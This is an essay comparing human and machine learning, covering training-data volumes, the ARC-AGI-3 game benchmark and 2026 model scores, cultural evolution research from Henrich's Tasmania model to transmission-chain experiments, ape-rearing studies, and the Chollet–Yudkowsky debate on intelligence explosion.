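People most often compare human and machine learning by counting words. In 2017, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published day-long recordings from 329 American families with children under four. The average child was within earshot of about 12,000 adult words a day, or roughly 4.5 million a year. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, allows at most 100 million words, because its organisers estimate that children hear fewer than that by age 13.

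Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. That is 270,000 times BabyLM's limit of 100 million words. A child who heard 12,000 words a day would need about six million years to hear that many.

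The same calculation for GPT-3 gives a ratio of about 2,250. The ratio rose more than a hundredfold in five years because developers had found that more text made better models, so it doesn't show the minimum a model needs. On the tests in BabyLM's first year, which mostly covered grammar and basic comprehension, the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Learning grammar apparently does not require that much text. The rest of what a large model learns may require far more text than grammar does, but much of it is knowledge no child has, such as the 119 languages and dialects Qwen3 works in.

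### Eyes, bodies and genes

Children also learn from what they see and do, and they inherit a brain that evolution has shaped. Counting these sources changes the ratio enormously. LeCun, who has often argued for counting vision, assumes that each of the two million or so fibres in the optic nerves carries about one byte a second. A child who is awake for 13 hours a day would therefore receive about 440 terabytes through the eyes by age 13. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes of instructions.

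For comparison, 36 trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 144 terabytes.

| Counted on the human side, to age 13 | Size | Qwen3's training text is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 0.6 gigabytes | 240,000 times as large |
| Words and genome | 1.4 gigabytes | about 100,000 times as large |
| Words, genome and vision | 440 terabytes | a third as large |

Counting the information that evolution passed on through the genome therefore only about halves the ratio. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that information, and counting every animal that lived in that time would give a very different ratio.

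When vision is counted, a child receives more bytes than a model's training text contains, but bytes are a poor measure of what a child can learn from. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every night receives many visual signals but little new information. If compression could shrink the visual signals a hundredfold and the text tenfold, the text would again be larger, at about three times the size of the visual data. Many recent models also train on images and video, which would add to the machine's total.

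Blind children are better evidence that these visual signals do not explain human learning. They receive almost none of the 440 terabytes, yet they learn to speak, reason and do mathematics. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child who understood "look" as an instruction to explore with her hands. When asked to look up, she reached upwards, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads.

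She was still exploring, though, and a learner that chooses its own experience may need less of it. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked learned to judge depth normally. This supports counting bodily experience, but measuring it by useful actions rather than bytes.

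An adult who picks up a new card game in ten minutes already has decades of experience with rules, objects and opponents. A trained language model also starts with a lot of earlier experience. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can therefore set aside each learner's history, give both the same unfamiliar task, and count how much more experience each needs.

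### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 compares people and machines on simple video games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, select a cell or undo a move, and nothing changes until the player acts. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what winning might mean and plan how to do it (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on the core knowledge that infants seem to have.

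The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic controls. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and are designed to differ from the public ones, so that practising on the public games helps less. Half of the 110 are for testing commercial models, and the rest are for an annual competition.

About 500 members of the public provided the human comparison, though ARC Prize's counts range from 458 to 486. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game. At least ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if two or more of them finished all its levels.

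When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that the people tested solved them all as a group, not that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games that add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. A machine that solved every game would therefore do what few, if any, of these people could have done alone.

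### How the score works

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether the player wins. If people need h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a maximum of 115%. A machine that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring is meant to penalise systems that try everything until something works. In official tests of commercial models, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number of actions anyway, when the score would be 4%.

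Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a machine matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. Only moves in the game count as actions, however much a model reasons between them.

The human baseline was originally the second-best player's action count. Months before Astra's release, ARC Prize changed it to the median of the players who finished the level, because in at least one game a lucky early choice could allow a record low count. If five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 15 and 20 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25% against the second-best player and 49% against the median. ARC Prize said that this change and a higher cap together affected scores by about half a percentage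 point, but frontier models were then scoring close to zero, and the choice of baseline matters more as machines improve. The median leaves out everyone who gave up on the level, so it is a stricter standard than the performance of an average member of the public.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. In July, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% and solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

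| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the high scores from October and November. The matching standard scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results the foundation released on December 4.

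In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and software condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI had argued for this change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game had finished it.

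ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a common setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason to rank models by the standard score, but the setup that preserves a model's reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human participants could remember their thoughts between moves. Preserving the reasoning also mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning, and it scored at least 96.7% at every level with its reasoning preserved. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

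Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels in the setup that preserves its reasoning, using about half as many actions on average. Its notes show that it did this by turning each game into a compact code that recorded where objects were, which controls moved them and which steps remained in its plan. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

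Smaller systems have also made progress. ARC Prize's annual competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model, one graphics card and nine hours. The entry used short bursts of moves to test guesses about a game, and it kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The model's weights never changed in response to the test games.

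### Efficient at the game, expensive to prepare

These results refute the claim that machines always need more experience than people to learn an unfamiliar task. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented its dataset as evidence that "We do not yet have AGI," but the gap that the dataset recorded has since closed. ARC Prize also said in the April paper that models' reasoning was tied to what they had learned about a subject and that people's reasoning was not. Astra's success in games that require almost no outside knowledge counts against the first claim, and the accountants and bridge players whom Kilov discusses count against the second.

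The results are much less informative about learning during training. Astra may need fewer actions than a person to learn a new game, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Sutskever's complaint also covered training, and nobody has built a system that starts with only as much experience as a child has and learns ARC-AGI-3 as well as an adult does.

Astra may also have practised on similar games during its training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them and train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt contained only numbers. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to anticipate, and narrow preparation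 can transfer badly. A specially built tool raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. But the companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the leading models had practised.

Astra needs the least experience, but efficiency can also be measured in money and energy. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If people finish 42% of the games they try, a finished game costs about $35. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, roughly ten times as much. The brain almost certainly uses less energy than Astra, and the gap is probably far larger than the gap in cost. ARC Prize estimates that a participant's brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. If electricity made up only 1% of Astra's bill, it would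 cost about $3.40 per game, some 5,000 times the figure for the brain.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove a machine was an AGI, and it repeated this when Astra nearly achieved a perfect score. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a limited set of moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A nurse on a busy ward has none of these advantages. The patient's condition changes while the nurse is thinking, the same drug can affect two people differently, and there is no clear signal of success at the end of the shift.

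On September 3, Marcus (2026) raised a similar objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive and felt vindicated by its use of explicit symbols, which he had long argued AI would need. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works and had given an early look to enthusiasts but not sceptics.

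Models from three companies have now passed 97% on games they had not seen, which partly resolves the question about robustness but not the one about open-ended work. Astra scored about 21% on real freelance projects, which supports Marcus on the second question, although those projects also test skills such as video editing that have little to do with learning quickly. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

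### Learning that lasts

Participants at the San Francisco testing centre kept whatever they learned from the games, whereas Astra's weights did not change from playing them. ARC-AGI-3 cannot measure whether a model is capable of the lifelong learning that Sutskever emphasised in people. A player has to remember earlier levels of the same game, but the designers made the games different enough that playing one should help little with the next.

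Notes are a partial substitute. Frieder's agent could use its files to continue after its working memory had filled up, and an office assistant could keep similar files about a company's customers for years. Patel argued in 2025 that notes are not enough for many skills. He imagined a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt, sends the student away after a mistake, and writes advice for the next one. No student would learn to play this way, however good the advice became.

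The case of Henry Molaison shows that the brain, too, treats skills and facts differently. After surgery in 1953, he lost most of his ability to form new memories. Over several days he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he never remembered having done it before. A model with a notebook is nearly the opposite, because it can look up what happened yesterday but has not become more skilled from practice.

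Developers could let a model's weights keep changing as it works, but new learning tends to overwrite old learning in neural networks. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it rapidly forgot the first sums as it learned the second. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids this by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them to the cortex, which changes slowly and can mix the new with the old.

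Engineers already have methods for making systems learn quickly. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, the best systems adjusted their weights on the few examples that came with each puzzle, which helped raise the top score on the first ARC benchmark to 53.5%. But a puzzle takes minutes, and the system can discard the adjustment afterwards, whereas an employee has to keep learning for years without forgetting how to do the job. A company that let its model keep learning like this would have to test it again, because the model would have changed somewhat since its release.

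## How much of human ability comes from culture

Other people had already worked out most of what a person learns. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours does not have to invent the steering wheel, the road signs or the habit of checking the mirror. Some anthropologists conclude that what looks like individual intelligence is largely technique passed down by other people, which a copy of one brain would lack.

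Those who attribute much of human ability to culture point to cumulative culture. People pass on knowledge and techniques and improve them over generations, until no one could invent them alone. The best-known examples are cases of European explorers who starved where local people lived well.

In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers then tried to make the flour themselves. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they apparently left out the steps that make it safe. Burke and Wills ate large amounts, grew weaker and died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was alive when a rescue party arrived that September.

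Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 129 men became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846, and all of them died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen and his six companions spent two winters on the same island, beginning in 1903. They learned from the Netsilik Inuit how to dress in furs and build snow houses, and all seven left the island alive.

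The comparison between Franklin and Amundsen is not entirely fair, because local hunting probably could not have fed 129 men, and disease may have weakened them. Still, *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) cites the failures of explorers as evidence that human brains are "rather limited in isolation". Explorers with normal brains and strong reasons to use them could not work out in a year or two what their neighbours knew. But within months King and Amundsen learned enough to survive, so one brain can quickly absorb techniques that took generations to develop.

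### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a society invents things roughly as a brain thinks, with people in place of nerve cells. People copy whoever is successful at something, such as making nets. Most copies are slightly worse than the original, but occasionally a lucky mistake or a deliberate change produces a better net. The next learners copy whoever is now the most successful, so the improvement spreads and the failures disappear. After many rounds, the group has a technique that nobody designed as a whole and that its users may not understand.

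Three things affect how fast this happens. One is how many people a learner can observe, since a larger and better-connected group is more likely to include someone exceptionally good. Another is how accurately people copy, which teaching and writing improve. The last is how much the copies vary, since more variation produces more failures but also more of the rare successes that others can copy.

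Contact between groups also lets people combine ideas that developed separately. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that accumulate inventions independently and then exchange migrants, whose knowledge makes new combinations possible. In the model, a small change in population size can have a disproportionately large effect on the number of inventions.

Muthukrishna and Henrich give many examples of inventions that owed little to a lone genius, though they admit that nobody has checked a random sample of inventions to see how common such cases are. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some accidentally touched a hot stove, but he also had to recognise what he had seen. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute this to his earlier contact with a rubber company, which had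 taught him what problem needed solving. That may not be the full explanation, because other people who knew about the problem had presumably spilled rubber too.

### How a population could lose a skill

If numbers help a group to improve its techniques, a group that shrinks or becomes isolated might lose some of them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put this into a simple model. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. The copies also vary, and β measures by how much. With N learners, the average change in skill per generation is

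−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is how far the best of N copies can be expected to exceed a typical one. The skill improves only if this outweighs the loss in copying, which requires N to be greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

Suppose β is 1 for two skills, while α is 7 for the simpler one and 8 for the harder one.

| | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
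|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler skill | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder skill | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |

A fall from 4,000 learners to 800 slows the improvement of the simpler skill but makes the harder one decline. People would eventually give up the harder skill for something easier to learn. Because the model uses the logarithm of N, halving the group lowers the rate of improvement by the same amount whether it starts with 4,000 learners or 400.

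Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People had walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were roughly 4,000 Tasmanians, from which Henrich estimates that about 800 people were learning any one skill. The Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

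Archaeologists at Rocky Cape, on the north coast, found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and bone tools then vanished from the record. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time, although one archaeologist suspects the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools improved slightly over the period, which fits the model if they were easier to learn to make than bone tools.

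The cold climate does not seem to explain the difference. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lies about ten degrees further south than Tasmania, yet its people fished with nets and spears and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

### The archaeologists' objections

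Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that the Tasmanians' tools met their needs, and that changes in how they obtained food explained the record better than a shortage of experts. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, wrote that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built waterproof shelters, which are harder to make than bone points, whereas the model predicts that a shrinking population will lose its hardest skills first.

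This is a strong objection to the Tasmanian example. Henrich's longer list includes things the Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed", and only a loss would show that skills decline in the way he describes. Henrich also calls the Tasmanians' boats crude, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy.

They also disagree about whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues say that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Krist Vaesen simulated learners who copied the most common behaviour and found no link between population size and skill. Henrich had already defended the assumption that everyone copies the best person in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). He argued that if learners can reach only a local expert, the effective population is smaller still, which makes losses more likely. His model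 also gives the same threshold when most people learn from a parent, as long as some of them copy the best. These arguments answer the objection that few people meet the greatest expert, but they don't address the possibility that people choose whom to copy for reasons other than skill.

Comparisons between living societies have not settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages. Six found no effect of population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), one of the two exceptions, found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger of 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard also co-wrote the critique with Vaesen, and they point out that larger societies have more specialists, who get more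 practice, which could explain the link without Henrich's model. Henrich can reply that a census does not measure how many people a learner can observe, but this also makes his theory harder to test.

The dispute over the Tasmanian case is mainly about population size. Both sides accept that people learn most of their techniques from earlier generations, and the argument that culture supplies much of human ability does not depend on that case.

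### Improving a wheel without understanding it

A technique can improve without anyone learning why it works, at least in some conditions. Maxime Derex and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. The wheel went faster if the weights were close to the axle, or if they were placed to raise its centre of mass, which gave it a better start.

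The experimenters arranged 70 French students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to speed up the wheel, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students scored an average of 4.6 out of 10, and the last scored 4.5.

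Another 70 students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Students who inherited a theory about one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because the theory narrowed what they tried.

This is good evidence that selection across generations can produce some of the improvements that people usually credit to insight, but it does not show that thinking was unnecessary. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, points out that "Learners do not tinker at random." The students avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel down. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding improved along with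 the wheel, so the original result may depend on details of the procedure. A wheel with two relevant factors is also much simpler than a bow or a kayak.

Experiments on group size have also given mixed results. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite three sets of experiments in which people who could learn from more demonstrators did better at complex tasks. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with 543 students who made paper planes. Each student in a chain saw planes made by one, two or four members of the previous generation and then made one plane. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when students saw one plane and by 0.22 metres when they saw two, but fell by 0.23 metres when they saw four.

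Students in the larger groups tended to copy the better planes, but less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. In some of the earlier experiments, learners could pick out the best demonstrator and ignore the others. A larger group may therefore help only if its members can find its best work. Some students in Fay and colleagues' study worked alone and made eight planes each. They improved by 1.38 metres, which shows how much an individual can learn by trial and error, although they had far more practice than anyone in a chain.

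### What schooling does to test scores

Culture may also improve the abilities that intelligence tests measure. People with more education score higher, but this could be because children who score well stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore combined only studies that had a way to separate the effect of education on scores from the effect of scores on education. Across 142 results covering 615,812 people, an extra year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 points on a scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

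The size of the effect depended on the method. Studies that compared people with equal earlier scores but different amounts of later education found a gain of about 1 point per year of schooling, while studies of changes in the law found about 2 points. In Norway, a reform in the 1960s added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different districts, and each extra year raised the scores of young men entering military service by about 3.7 points. The largest estimate, about 5 points, came from comparing children born just before and just after the school-entry cutoff. Those children were about ten years old when tested, and 38 of the 86 results came from tests of things schools teach directly, such as arithmetic, so this figure probably overstates any lasting effect on reasoning.

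Muthukrishna and Henrich write that among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, age accounted for 52% of the variation in children's test scores in villages with schools, but less than 1% in villages without them. This suggests that school, rather than growing up, raises scores on such tests, although the villages may have differed in other ways.

Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude that IQ tests measure access to a society's useful knowledge and ways of thinking. This would explain why average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change. But tests that depend on culture can also measure other things, and Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that genes and nutrition may also produce differences within a population. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had left open whether school changes the brain's underlying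 abilities or just makes people better at tests. A 2015 study of older Scots by Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary suggested that education improved particular skills but not the g factor.

### Apes raised among people

Apes raised in human homes have learned much less than children do, which suggests that culture does not explain all of human ability. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, alongside their ten-month-old son Donald. Gua learned to use a cup and a spoon, but in nine months she did not learn to speak, and Donald started copying her food barks. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes spent years trying to teach a chimpanzee called Viki to talk, and she learned about four words.

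Speech is an unfair test, since apes have poor control of their voices. The bonobo Kanzi learned to communicate by pointing to symbols, and in a study published in 1993 he responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But two-year-olds normally go on to tell stories and argue with their parents, which Kanzi never did. The apes had access to much the same culture as the children, so something in the individual human brain must allow people to use it.

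Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared apes with young children in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007). They tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two to three, according to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*. Some tasks concerned space, quantity and causes, such as working out which tool would do a job. Others required them to learn by imitation, communicate without words or judge what someone else intended.

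The children and the chimpanzees each solved about 68% of the physical tasks, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children solved about 74% and both kinds of ape about a third. In one social task, an experimenter demonstrated how to get food out of a tube. Most of the children copied the method, but the apes "bit, scratched and pummeled the container", according to Scientific American.

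Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that people have a special talent for learning from others, not just more general intelligence. Frans de Waal and three other primatologists objected that the children had worked with members of their own species and the apes had not. Age also matters, because the apes were three to 21 years old and many were adults. A two-year-old who matches an adult chimpanzee at physical reasoning still has most of her mental development ahead of her. The study shows that social skills develop early in people, but it can't show that adult physical reasoning comes only from culture.

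Jason Collins writes in a 2016 review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* that a trained chimpanzee often beats people at remembering the positions of numbers that flash briefly on a screen. The advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because people improve a great deal with practice.

### Reasoning as well as copying

Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that people survive by working out causes and effects, which lets them invent traps, poisons and tools faster than plants and animals can evolve defences. He argues that language and cooperation evolved with this ability because knowledge is more valuable to people who can share it. In an earlier passage that Muthukrishna and Henrich quote, he wrote that an idea arises when someone "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity".

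Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argued in *The elephant in the room* (2020) that theories of culture had largely left out technical reasoning, the ability to understand how objects act on one another. Someone who watches an expert make an axe has to work out which movements matter. Damage to part of the left parietal cortex can make people bad both at using familiar tools and at solving mechanical problems with unfamiliar ones. Osiurak and Reynaud think people reconstruct a technique when they learn it, so good imitation depends on good reasoning.

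This seems right for skills such as toolmaking, but less so for the many customs that people follow without knowing why they work. The explorers who made nardoo flour could reason about it, but they did not work out that it would destroy a vitamin nobody had yet discovered. The Yandruwandha did not know about vitamins either, but they had a safe recipe for nardoo.

Both accounts hold that something evolved in the human brain, but they disagree about what. Muthukrishna and Henrich believe that human brains grew large mainly to acquire and store culture, and that this process was more likely to begin in animals that were already good at learning alone. Both accounts therefore support the claim that an individual brain contributes something essential. They differ on whether an engineer should begin by building a talent for learning from others or for working out causes.

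### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet used the cultural argument against the prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, uses its greater intelligence to improve it again, and continues until it is far beyond human control. He argued that intelligence is not a property of the brain alone. He asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body, at the bottom of the sea, would survive for more than a few days. He also cited children who grew up without human company and never acquired normal language.

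He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. Exceptionally clever individuals rarely achieve exceptional things, because their circumstances limit them. No single brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself, but he expected civilisation as a whole to do so gradually. On this view, a better artificial brain would make less difference than people feared, because the rest of civilisation would still limit what it could achieve.

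Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in detail a few weeks later. His most important point was that chimpanzees and people have lived on the same planet with the same materials, yet only people have travelled to the Moon. Raising a chimpanzee in a human environment does not remove the difference, so brains must matter a great deal, even if they need an environment to work in.

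How much culture explains depends on who is being compared. A farmer of 5,000 years ago and a modern engineer have almost the same brain, so culture must explain most of the difference in what they can do. Donald, a human child, and Gua, a chimpanzee, grew up in the same house, so biology must explain most of the difference between them. Culture and biology also depend on each other, since the engineer needs culture to build a rocket and Gua could not use a library without a human brain. Nobody can therefore say that culture accounts for a fixed percentage of human ability.

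The evidence from apes counts against Chollet's strongest claim, which was about limits on what a better brain could do. A change in brain design that was modest relative to the whole history of animal brains gave people access to cumulative culture. Chollet argued that a further change would have only a small effect and Yudkowsky that it would have a huge one, but neither showed this. Two years after his essay, Chollet called the gain in generality from people pooling their efforts "incremental". This may be consistent with the essay if civilisation mostly makes people more powerful and does less to widen the range of problems they can understand.

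In October 2017, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without some of the human culture around the game. It played against itself and saw no human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and it rediscovered opening sequences that people had developed over centuries. This method suits Go because the rules are fixed and a program can play millions of games quickly. It would not have helped Burke and Wills, who could not run millions of trials to learn how to eat nardoo safely.

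### Machines that inherit culture

Most AI systems can draw on human culture. Language models train on writing that contains much of the knowledge people have accumulated, including proofs, recipes, repair manuals and legal arguments. If human ability comes partly from the brain and partly from what earlier generations left behind, developers can give a machine much of that inheritance. The cultural argument then changes what developers have to build, but it does not show that general intelligence is unachievable.

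Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans conclude instead, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), that it is a mistake to see such models as intelligent agents. They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though the price is not an intelligent agent. They argue that a model similarly summarises and reorganises what people have written, and that its output can lose or distort some of it.

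The comparison explains why a model can know so much without having lived anywhere or done anything. It is a less convincing reason to deny that a model could be intelligent, because Muthukrishna and Henrich say something similar about people, whose "smarts are substantially culturally acquired". A woman who teaches her son long division is passing on a technique she did not invent, and nobody takes this as evidence that she has no mind.

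Whether a model can add to the knowledge it inherits matters more. In 2023, Gopnik and two colleagues reported that language models did worse than young children at choosing an unusual object for a task. For example, a teapot with a round base is more useful than a ruler for drawing a circle without a compass, although a ruler has more to do with drawing. Later models have done much better on unfamiliar problems. The rules of the private ARC-AGI-3 games were unpublished, but GPT-6 Astra worked out most of them in fewer actions than the median person. A summary of existing knowledge could not do that unless it included general methods for finding things out, which are close to what people mean by intelligence.

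Writing also leaves out part of culture. Henrich notes that if an expert recommends one kind of wood for arrows but uses another, learners tend to copy what the expert does. A system trained only on text would learn only the recommendation. Video and robots may fill some of this gap, but a great deal of skill in kitchens, workshops and operating theatres has never been recorded.

Henrich's model also suggests a limit on what copies of a machine can gain from each other. Software can copy itself perfectly, so α is zero and no skill ever has to be lost. But if identical copies all do the same thing, β is also zero, and a million of them improve no faster than one. To benefit from their numbers as people do, they would have to try different things, recognise which results were better and pass those on.

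## How far science depends on institutions, tools and division of labour

Hassabis defended the generality of the human brain by pointing to science and the Boeing 747. A critic can reply that no single brain produced either. In 2015, two teams at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. None of these authors could have built the accelerator, the detectors and the software alone, and probably none understood all of it in detail.

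On this view, the measurement is evidence of what a large organisation with a 27-kilometre machine can do, and hardly any evidence of an individual's ability. If the rest of modern science is similar, the general intelligence belongs to the laboratory as a whole, including its instruments, records and specialists.

### Discoveries made more than once

Sociologists first made this case by counting discoveries that several people made independently. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, someone will put them together. In 1961, Robert Merton reported on 264 cases he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51 and four in 17. Merton thought that even a genius was replaceable,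 but only by many other scientists. For example, the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that 30 other scientists, between them, also made.

Derek de Solla Price noticed in 1963 that chance would produce much the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Two people will reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. Scaled to Merton's 179 doubles, this predicts 60 triples and 15 quadruples, close to the numbers Merton found. But nobody would reach for 368 of the apples, so a large number of multiple discoveries does not show that every discovery was bound to happen.

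Multiple discoveries are good evidence that science could usually have managed without any particular person, but they do little to show that it could have managed without individual thought. Newton and Leibniz, for example, each worked out calculus independently from similar earlier mathematics.

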